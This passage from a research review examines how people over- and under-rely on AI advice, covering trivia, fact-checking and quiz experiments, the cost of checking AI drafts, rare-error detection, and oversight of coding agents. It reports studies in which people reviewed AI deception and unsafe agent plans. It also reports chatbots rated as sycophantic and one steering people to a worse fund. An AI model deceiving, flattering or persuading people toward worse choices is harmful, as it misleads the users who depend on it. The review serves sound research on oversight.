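| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| **On request, with a reminder of the payments at every question** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right answers | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| **AI advice shown automatically** | | | | |
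| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right answers | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people somewhat more careful. With the reminders, they asked the AI for advice on 76% of questions instead of 88%, and got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that having an AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money helped a little with or without AI, but far too little to make up for the harm AI did.

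Under these payment rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people who had AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, so people guessed too readily even without AI.

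The loss was probably larger because people believed the AI. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average and were right 17% of the time. The ratings aren't exactly probabilities, but someone who thought an answer was 73.5% likely to be right would expect to gain 4.7 cents by giving it, so small payments for accuracy wouldn't discourage that person from answering. People without AI rated their confidence at 37.7 and were right 33% of the time, so their confidence was much closer to their accuracy.

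This is strong evidence that people can be badly misled by an AI that fails without warning, but weak evidence that they rely on AI too much in general. Participants who were used to getting right answers from AI had some reason to expect them here. The questions were also of a kind that weak models tend to get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered them correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right. If people stopped saying "I don't know" just as readily in that case, most of the answers they gave instead would be right.

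### Fewer corrections but more right answers

Shi and colleagues used an AI that was right more often than not, so their data include both kinds of mistake. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, covering factual questions, reasoning problems, signs of deception by an AI and dangerous plans by AI agents. At least three people judged each item, and the group's answer was the most common one. One kind of help was a list of three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. The list was in random order, so people couldn't tell which answer the model had ranked first.

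On items that Sonnet got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, while groups with the list were right only 20.6%. On items that Sonnet got right, groups with the list scored 7.3 percentage points higher than groups without help. The table converts these figures into right answers per 1,000 items.

| | No help | List of three answers | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 | 0 |
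| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 | 653 |
| All items | 625 | 617 | 653 |

The first row looks like over-reliance, because people with help corrected 56 fewer errors. The second looks like under-reliance, because people missed 107 items that Sonnet got right, even though the right answer was on the list in most cases. Someone who ignored the list would have got slightly more items right than the groups that used it, and someone who copied Sonnet's own answer would have got more right still.

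A second kind of help had a similar pattern. Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. On items Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it. On items Gemini got right, accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher with the help, so overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the help caused the differences. They also compared people's answers with the ones the models gave when working alone, which weren't always the ones people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. On one of these sets, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the list of three, and poor suggestions could explain much of that drop.

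The researchers hid which answer was Sonnet's first choice, so people could not simply defer to it. On questions about whether an AI was lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer. Picking at random from the three answers would have succeeded a third of the time. Apparently, people tended to pick the same wrong answers as Sonnet. A user who trusted AI less would still have trouble with such a list.

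Help seems to have made people less willing to flag plans as unsafe. People without help failed to flag 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for people with the list and 15.1% for people with Gemini's help. People with either kind of help were also more accurate on safe plans. A measure that counts missed unsafe plans and wrongly flagged safe plans equally could show an improvement, but people who have to live with the unsafe plans probably wouldn't consider it one.

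### Overrating one's own knowledge

The strongest case for under-reliance comes from Agarwal and colleagues, whose participants earned rewards for classifying statements as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated, meaning about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

If x is the AI's probability, a person who simply follows the AI will be right with probability

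max(x, 1 − x)

Following a rating of 90% or 10% gives an accuracy of 90%, because a rating of 10% means that the statement is probably false. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x), the share of statements people classified correctly when they saw the rating x. When x was close to 0 or 1, V(x) was significantly lower than max(x, 1 − x), the accuracy of following the rating alone. People would have made fewer mistakes on those statements if they had relied only on the rating.

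In the fact-checking data, people gave the AI's ratings about the right weight but gave too much weight to their own information. This points to a cause other than distrust of AI, which is an obvious explanation and one that an earlier paper that Agarwal worked on had suggested.

For example, suppose an AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a person has independent evidence that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the person should divide the AI's odds by the strength of that evidence. But the person overrates the evidence by squaring its strength, so evidence worth 4 to 1 seems worth 16 to 1.

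| Strength of the person's evidence against the statement | Correct probability that it is true | Probability the person arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 86% | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | 69% | 36% |

In the last row, the person reads the AI's rating correctly but still calls the statement false when it is probably true. Telling this person that the AI is accurate would not help, because they already believe it.

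In the first row, the person has nothing to overrate and accepts the AI's figure as it is. This may explain part of the difference between fact-checking and the film questions. Few people remember which hairstyle a minor character wore, and people without AI had an average confidence of only 29.6 out of 100 when no money was at stake. People with so little evidence of their own would follow the AI even if they overrated what they knew, and would be wrong whenever it was.

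Participants in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident. On the economic view, people should check less when the AI is less likely to be wrong, so this isn't necessarily over-reliance. The drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less precise. People can therefore work less because of an AI and still give its advice too little weight.

People relied on the AI too little, but not necessarily by much. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that at least 7.7% of people's mistakes came from combining the two sources badly. People who saw the AI's ratings still did significantly better than people who didn't, so they benefited from the advice even though they underweighted it.

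Letting GPT-4o decide when it was confident and leaving the uncertain statements to people worked best, and beat letting the AI decide everything. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. If an ordinary participant overruled an AI that good, it would almost always count as under-reliance on this benchmark.

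### Quiz teams that made both mistakes

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players who wanted to win. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games alongside 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. In the bonus rounds, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Even someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have been right only 77.6% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

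By the formula used earlier, these rates give a d′ of nearly 4, far above the 0.4 or so in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The quiz made the choice easier in some ways. In about half of cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, so it had little to give up. In those cases it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Experts can also recognise a right answer that they couldn't recall, such as a composer's name, but someone looking at a photograph of a mole can't recognise the right answer in this way.

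Agreement could still mislead the teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. If Gor and colleagues calculated this figure the same way as the overall 3.9%, such cases made up at most about 6% of the chances to switch. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time.

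In the game's tossup rounds, over-reliance was the more common mistake, though the same players more often under-relied on AI in the bonus rounds. In a tossup, an AI could answer by itself before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each decision with the best possible timing, given perfect knowledge of what the AI would do next. Teams muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time, though the early decisions came 9.8 questions too soon on average.

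It is harsh to judge muting decisions against perfect knowledge, because a team has to see some wrong answers before it can conclude that an AI is unreliable. Even a team that learned as well as possible would often mute an AI late. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on. Teams also improved with practice. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later.

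### Liking an AI and following it

Surveys can't settle whether people rely too much on AI, because what people say about AI advice may not match whether they follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* notes that some studies suggest a strong preference for human advice, while others find that people accept AI advice just as readily. It describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from people who have to decide whether to follow it.

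Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring human advisers to machines. To learn whether this preference affects behaviour, researchers have to measure it separately from how much the advice influences people. Musso and Kappes (2023) did this in two investment games, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked participants which kind of adviser they preferred, then measured how much participants used advice from an AI or a human over 26 or 32 rounds with real incentives.

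Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a gap between people's opinions of AI advisers and their behaviour. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic (too eager to please). The AIs shared more facts and gave their opinion more often. Yet the three groups donated similar amounts.

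This shows that people can trust an adviser more without following it more. It doesn't count as under-reliance, because there is no right amount to donate. Donations may depend on settled values that a conversation does little to change. If so, people could be harder to persuade on questions of value than on questions of fact.

The result was very different when people made an investment choice that had a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one strictly better than the other. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share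 by almost 30 points.

The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers told people it belonged to a bank with an interest in the choice. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people had significantly less effect. Disclosure also made little difference to what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

### How the same habits lead to opposite results

Greubel and colleagues could have reported either that people rely on AI too much or that they benefit from its advice, depending on which fund the chatbot promoted. With a gain of 20 points from good advice and a loss of 30 from bad advice, a chatbot would help people on average if it promoted the better fund more than 60% of the time.

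The same reasoning applies to Shi and colleagues' data. The table shows how often people would be right with a better or worse AI if they responded to its list as they did to Sonnet's in the study.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | People without help | People with the list | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.5% | 52.1% | People rely on the AI too much |
| 65.3% (the actual figure) | 62.5% | 61.7% | Mixed |
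| 90% | 72.3% | 77.3% | People rely on the AI too little |

People would do better to ignore the list when the AI is right half the time. The list helps when the AI is right 90% of the time, but they are still almost 13 points less accurate than the AI. They treat right and wrong suggestions the same way in every row. In practice, people would probably notice some of the difference in accuracy and adjust, so the table exaggerates how much the results change. But a study of a single AI can't separate people's habits from the quality of that AI.

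The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Researchers who want to study over-reliance need plenty of AI errors, so they look for tasks on which the AI fails. Marcoccia and colleagues selected questions that their model nearly always got wrong, and Shi and colleagues used only datasets on which the models they tried were right less than 70% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. These experiments can show what people do when an AI is wrong, but not how often people encounter AI errors at work.

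When errors are rare, even a high rate of over-reliance may affect only a few answers. If the AI errs 1% of the time, people who accept 80% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones will accept 8 wrong answers and reject about 50 right ones in every 1,000. Using the earlier figures for time lost, however, the 8 wrong answers waste about ten times as much time as the 50 rejections.

It probably also matters whether people answer before they see the AI's advice. The quiz teams had to commit to an answer first, and they seldom gave it up when it was right. People with the film questions could look at the AI's answer first, and lost about two-thirds of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The comparison is loose, because the quiz players were experts, worked in teams and had better AIs. Having to ask for advice seems to matter less, since people said "I don't know" about as rarely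 when they had to request the AI's answer as when they saw it automatically.

Whether people form an opinion before seeing AI advice may also change how the advice affects their confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people in which AI advice that contradicted their judgement was associated with lower confidence, especially among those who rejected it. In the film experiments, AI advice more than doubled confidence when no money was at stake. AI advice may raise doubts in people who already have an opinion and remove them in people who don't. This would fit both results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the order in these experiments.

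People's skill affects both how much they should rely on AI and how much they do. For example, an expert who is right 95% of the time alone and a novice who is right 50% of the time might both use an AI that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. When they disagree with the AI, each sides with it 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. If all three make errors independently, the expert ends up right 86% of the time, 9 points worse than without the AI. The novice ends up right 68% of the time, 12 points worse than by always following it. The same rate of siding with the AI is therefore too high for the expert and too low for the novice.

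Real experts and novices behave differently, which can reverse this pattern. In the quiz, one of the strongest teams relied too little on its AI teammates, and one of the weakest relied on them too much. The mid-level teams had the best balance. Strong players were right to switch to the AI's answer less often than weak ones, since their own answers were better, but some switched too rarely, given that the AIs knew more than most of the teams. Nine teams are too few to establish a general rule about skill.

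One person can therefore make both mistakes. Someone who knows a company well may overrate that knowledge, as the fact-checkers did, and dismiss an AI's correct figure because it conflicts with one they half remember. The same person may then accept an invented detail about a competitor they have never studied because, like most people with the film questions, they know nothing that conflicts with it. Under Guo and colleagues' split between reliance loss and discrimination loss, this person would lose more by following the AI in the wrong places than by following it too often or too seldom.

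Whether the fact-checkers' habit is a mistake also depends on how much harm an error does. Agarwal and colleagues count every wrong classification equally, so by their measure a person who overrules a rating of 95% is usually making a mistake. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 5% chance of error justifies a ten-minute check, so the person would be right to check the answer before accepting it, but wrong to replace it with a hunch. In most of these experiments, people had to accept the AI's answer or give another, and none of the researchers measured how long people spent checking it against a source.

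## Whether checking holds up when errors are rare and outputs are long

On the economic view, a user should stop checking once the AI's error rate on a task falls below the break-even rate, q†, because checking then takes more time than it saves. Critics reply that users seldom know when an AI has become that accurate. They add that people who hardly ever find an error lose the habit of checking, and eventually the skill, so they won't be ready when an error matters. Long outputs are also a problem because an AI can produce work much faster than anyone can review it.

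### How many clean drafts it takes

Suppose a user audits k drafts and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ᵏ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q†, the user needs enough drafts to make a clean run unlikely at that rate:

(1 − q†)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, which gives k ≥ ln 20/(−ln(1 − q†)), or about 3/q†

Lijo takes this rule from medical statistics. The table applies it to errors that take five minutes to find on average.

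| Break-even rate q† | Time saved by catching an error | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 10 hours | 352 |
| 0.1% | 83 hours | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 833 hours | 29,956 |

Someone who writes one brief a week would need almost seven years to audit 352. Auditing 30,000 drafts at 15 minutes each would take nearly four years of full-time work, so only an organisation that handles many similar drafts could audit that many. A good AI can also fail the test, since one that errs at half the 0.85% break-even rate has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. A user who allows one error would need to audit about 560.

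An economist could argue that a user who wants to save time on average should compare q† with their best estimate of the error rate, rather than require 95% confidence. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, the best estimate after k clean drafts is 1/(k + 2), which falls below 0.85% after 117 drafts. That is a third of Lijo's number, but still more drafts than most people will check carefully.

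An audit also covers only the kind of work in the sample, and the drafts in that sample may not be independent. Lijo's 140 clean briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If a model that gets one brief from a set right always gets the others right, the sample amounts to 20 independent briefs, and the upper limit on the error rate is 14% instead of 2.1%. An audit also misses errors the auditor can't spot. If auditors catch 80% of errors, the 352 drafts become about 440. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the count has to start again.

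### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target in a series of images. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists later experiments that found it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards. Some of these groups look for very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

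*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. This threshold, called the criterion, shifted by an average of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) on a standardised scale where 0.8 usually counts as large. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%.

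A higher criterion can be the right response to rare targets, according to signal detection theory. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion misses about 7% of targets, the same as Wolfe's participants when half of the images contained one. If only 1% of images contain a target and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this person does best with a criterion that leads them to miss 51% of targets. Wolfe's participants missed 30%, so on these assumptions they should have been more reluctant to report a target. But if a miss does 60 times as much harm as a false alarm, someone using the best criterion misses only 9%, so Wolfe's participants missed far too many.

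The low-prevalence effect therefore counts against the economic view only if people fail to allow for the stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people allowed for them only partly. They found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

The strength of the effect among AI users is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. AI users seldom hear about the errors they missed, which suggests a weaker effect. But a user who checks a figure against its source learns immediately whether it is right, and many confirmations in a row could have the same influence as an experimenter's feedback.

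Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked people on a medical crowdsourcing platform to pick out blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells always made up 20% of the images people had to label, but people missed fewer of them when the images used for feedback contained a balanced mix of blasts and other cells.

In some experiments, people have searched for rare targets with advice from a machine. Computer-aided detection software highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram. *The message matters* (2024) reports that, compared with working without the software, people miss fewer of the cancers it highlights and more of those it doesn't. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), strong warnings about the software's mistakes reduced false alarms, but reduced missed cancers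 only when cancers were common.

These experiments made cancers rare, but they didn't test what happens when the software's errors are rare. In practice, those errors would be much rarer than cancers. If 3.5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10% of cancers, it misses a cancer in only about one mammogram in 2,900. Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers can't show this either, because it included at most one faulty draft at each of the two lowest error rates.

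### Checks that find nothing

Telling people to check everything may eventually make them check less. In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Rowe (2026) argues that universities give this instruction partly in the hope that students will catch errors and become sceptical. That can work while errors are frequent and crude. As models improve, the remaining errors are rarer and more plausible, so students put in effort and usually find nothing. Rowe compares this to what psychologists call extinction, in which a behaviour fades once it stops being rewarded. Students also take each error they miss for a correct answer, so the AI seems more reliable to them than it is.

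Rowe offers no data, but other evidence suggests that subtle errors are harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

Lijo's model can show when missed errors would lead people to give up. Suppose a user assumes that the errors they find are all the errors there are, and sets their checking time by that rate. Because they miss some errors, their estimate is too low. They then check for less time, find fewer errors, and lower the estimate again. The estimate, b, stops falling only if it reaches a value where

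b = q × (1 − q†/b)

This equation has a solution only when q is at least four times q†. With the usual costs, an AI that errs on 10% of drafts will seem to err on about 9%, and the user keeps checking. An AI that errs on 3% will seem to err on 2.2%, then 1.8%, then 1.6%, and after seven revisions the user stops checking.

This user loses about 6 minutes per draft on average by no longer checking, so the harm is modest as long as nothing changes. It could be much greater if the AI does worse on a new kind of task or the stakes rise, because someone who has stopped checking may not notice. The loop also depends on the user never learning about missed errors. A user who hears from clients about wrong figures, or who allows for errors they probably missed, can avoid it.

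Loss of skill would be harder to reverse than loss of habit. In 1983, long before language models, Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to supervise machines while taking away the practice they need to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar case about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Much of its evidence concerns shortcuts. For example, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People may take such shortcuts to save time, so this evidence doesn't show that anyone has become less able to check. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over months of AI use.

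### Where people overseeing an agent went wrong

Even people who check may miss an error because they check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's program was correct; in two, it failed the supplied tests; and in two, it passed the tests but had a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

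The hidden defects were mistakes that someone can miss at a quick look. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a timetable program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The table covers the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Share of the previous row |
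|---|---|---|
| Received a program with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Most participants were willing to check, but many didn't know what to look for. On 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. In the billing task, testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. On five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

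Someone who keeps running the same example will never find the billing defect. This is a problem for Lijo's model, in which every extra minute of checking has some chance of finding the error. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they recognised a defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If using AI erodes programming skill, it may also lead people to catch fewer errors, but the experiment didn't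 measure whether AI use erodes skill.

After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, even though they were no more likely to start a check. Their checks were better targeted, and they interpreted the results better.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a program that failed its tests. When one correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop may not hold up in a larger study. If it does, people quickly return to their usual level of wariness, which was too low to catch most of these defects.

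The experiment doesn't test what happens when errors are rare, since four of every six programs were faulty. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort, so some of the missed defects may reflect a sensible choice to put in less effort. With a more reliable agent, people would have fewer chances to learn which checks work.

### How review time limits the gain from AI

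Review takes up a large part of the time that AI could save. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how long an expert would take to do a professional task with an AI's help. The expert waits M minutes for a draft and reviews it for R minutes. If the draft isn't good enough, the expert does the task by hand in H minutes. If a share w of drafts are good enough, the average time is

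M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, and H was 404 minutes. Experts preferred its draft to a human's 39% of the time.

| How the expert works | Average time (minutes) | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Uses GPT-5's draft without review | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Reviews one draft, then redoes the task if necessary | 360 | 1.12 times |
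| Asks for new drafts until one is good enough | 291 | 1.39 times |
| Reviews one draft, if every draft is good enough | 113.5 | 3.6 times |

The 3.6 in the last row is the limit described earlier. It is slightly lower than 3.7 because GPT-5 takes a few minutes to write each draft. An equally fast AI whose drafts were good enough 90% of the time would make the expert 2.6 times faster.

The 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of ordinary review time, because it measures how long experts took the first time they graded a task. Someone who regularly reviews the same kind of work would probably be faster. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work when there is no AI. Other simplifications favour AI. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that reviewers never miss a bad draft, and they don't count the harm from disastrous mistakes. Other experts rated about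 3% of the AI drafts that had lost to a human's as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time than experts without AI (about 1.3 times faster), including the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Different people worked with and without AI, so differences between them could explain part of the gap. The experts with AI may also have spent some of the saved time improving their work. An AI judge found that another model's output matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI.

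People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but thought they had been 20% faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) attributes the slowdown to time spent explaining unfamiliar tasks and checking the results, although the experiment didn't establish the cause. AI has since improved, and in a late-2025 follow-up, nine returning developers took about 18% less time with it, according to Lijo's analysis. METR warned, however, that the choice of participants and tasks may have skewed the result.

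Longer outputs usually need more review. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of one-page briefs and an error takes five minutes to find. In Lijo's model, the best checking time is 4.3 minutes. If the AI is equally accurate on each page, a ten-page report has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an error takes ten times as long to find. The best checking time is then about 39 minutes, nearly as much per page as for the brief. Liang similarly expects the number of points at which a person has to check to grow in proportion to task length.

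An output's length is only a rough guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a short answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

Users can save review time by checking only the final result of a long task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice. Suppose a task has ten steps, the AI gets each right 95% of the time, each check takes five minutes, and the AI tries again whenever a check finds an error. Checking every step takes about 53 minutes on average. If the user checks only the end, the AI gets the whole task right on 60% of attempts, and checking takes about 8 minutes on average. But this assumes that a five-minute check of the final output will reveal a mistake made at any step. The programs with hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues'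 experiment passed their tests, so a final output can appear correct and still contain errors.

Errors that get past review can also delay other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that AI may shorten the average task while making a few tasks much longer, because missed errors come back as rework. For one worker with tasks arriving at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before a task begins:

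(tasks arriving per minute × average squared task time)/(2 × share of time the worker is free)

Suppose a task arrives every 75 minutes on average and takes exactly 60 minutes by hand. The average wait is two hours. With AI, suppose 95% of tasks take 20 minutes but the other 5% take 620 minutes because an error has to be undone. The average task now takes 50 minutes, yet the average wait rises to about six and a half hours, because each long repair delays every task behind it.

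## Whether to change the user or the way advice is given

Many AI errors get through because people don't check, check the wrong thing or run out of time. One approach is to change users, by making them warier or giving them a more accurate idea of where the AI fails. A rival approach is to change the interface, the workflow or who is responsible for errors, so that less depends on how wary users are.

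To judge either kind of measure, we need to know how much wrong advice people accept and how much right advice they reject. If a measure only makes people more suspicious, they accept less wrong advice but also reject more right advice. A measure raises d′ if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

### Warnings and short lessons

Adding a sentence of warning takes almost no effort. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning with 131 people who sorted images with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle phase when its accuracy fell as low as 45%. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but sometimes made mistakes, and they also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

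In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave about 400 people questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of objects to count. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school pupils eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. About half of the pupils had first spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well.

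| Measure | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay cautious (Peters and Scharlau) | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Reminder to verify, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 0.7 → 0.4 |

The d′ values aren't comparable between rows, because Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI.

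The reminder to verify worked best, because people made fewer mistakes of both kinds. But each person answered only two law questions, and the reminder didn't reliably improve performance in the counting task. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would stop noticing a reminder that never changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, describes a randomised trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice.

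The text about ChatGPT made pupils reject more right advice. They also accepted less wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If both effects are real, whether the text helps depends on the stakes and how often the AI is wrong. With the usual losses of 10 minutes for a needless rejection and 600 minutes for an accepted error, the text would save time only if the AI erred on more than about 4% of answers. Signal detection theory predicts this kind of trade-off when a measure makes people more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

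Other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru's experiment had only 36 pupils, so it can't show that short lessons fail in general.

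### Suspicion without checking

Blanchard and colleagues suggest why warnings often achieve little. Their review covers advisers backed by an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and from reliance, and trying to verify an answer from succeeding.

A warning is meant to raise scepticism, but people can become more sceptical without checking more or being less influenced by false advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the particular false statements the AI had made. The pupils who read about ChatGPT rejected more of its advice but took no longer to decide, so they may have become more suspicious without checking any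 more.

All 18 studies in the review looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. So when a warning fails, the data seldom show whether people ignored it or became suspicious but didn't check. A more noticeable warning might help people who ignored the first one, but people who were already suspicious need time to check or an easier way to do it.

### Telling users where the AI fails

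A published error rate should help users decide how long to spend checking, but not which answers to doubt. There is little direct evidence on its effects beyond Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which it helped people choose when to follow the AI somewhat more than highlighted words did. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which over-reliance fell after people read a short warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data.

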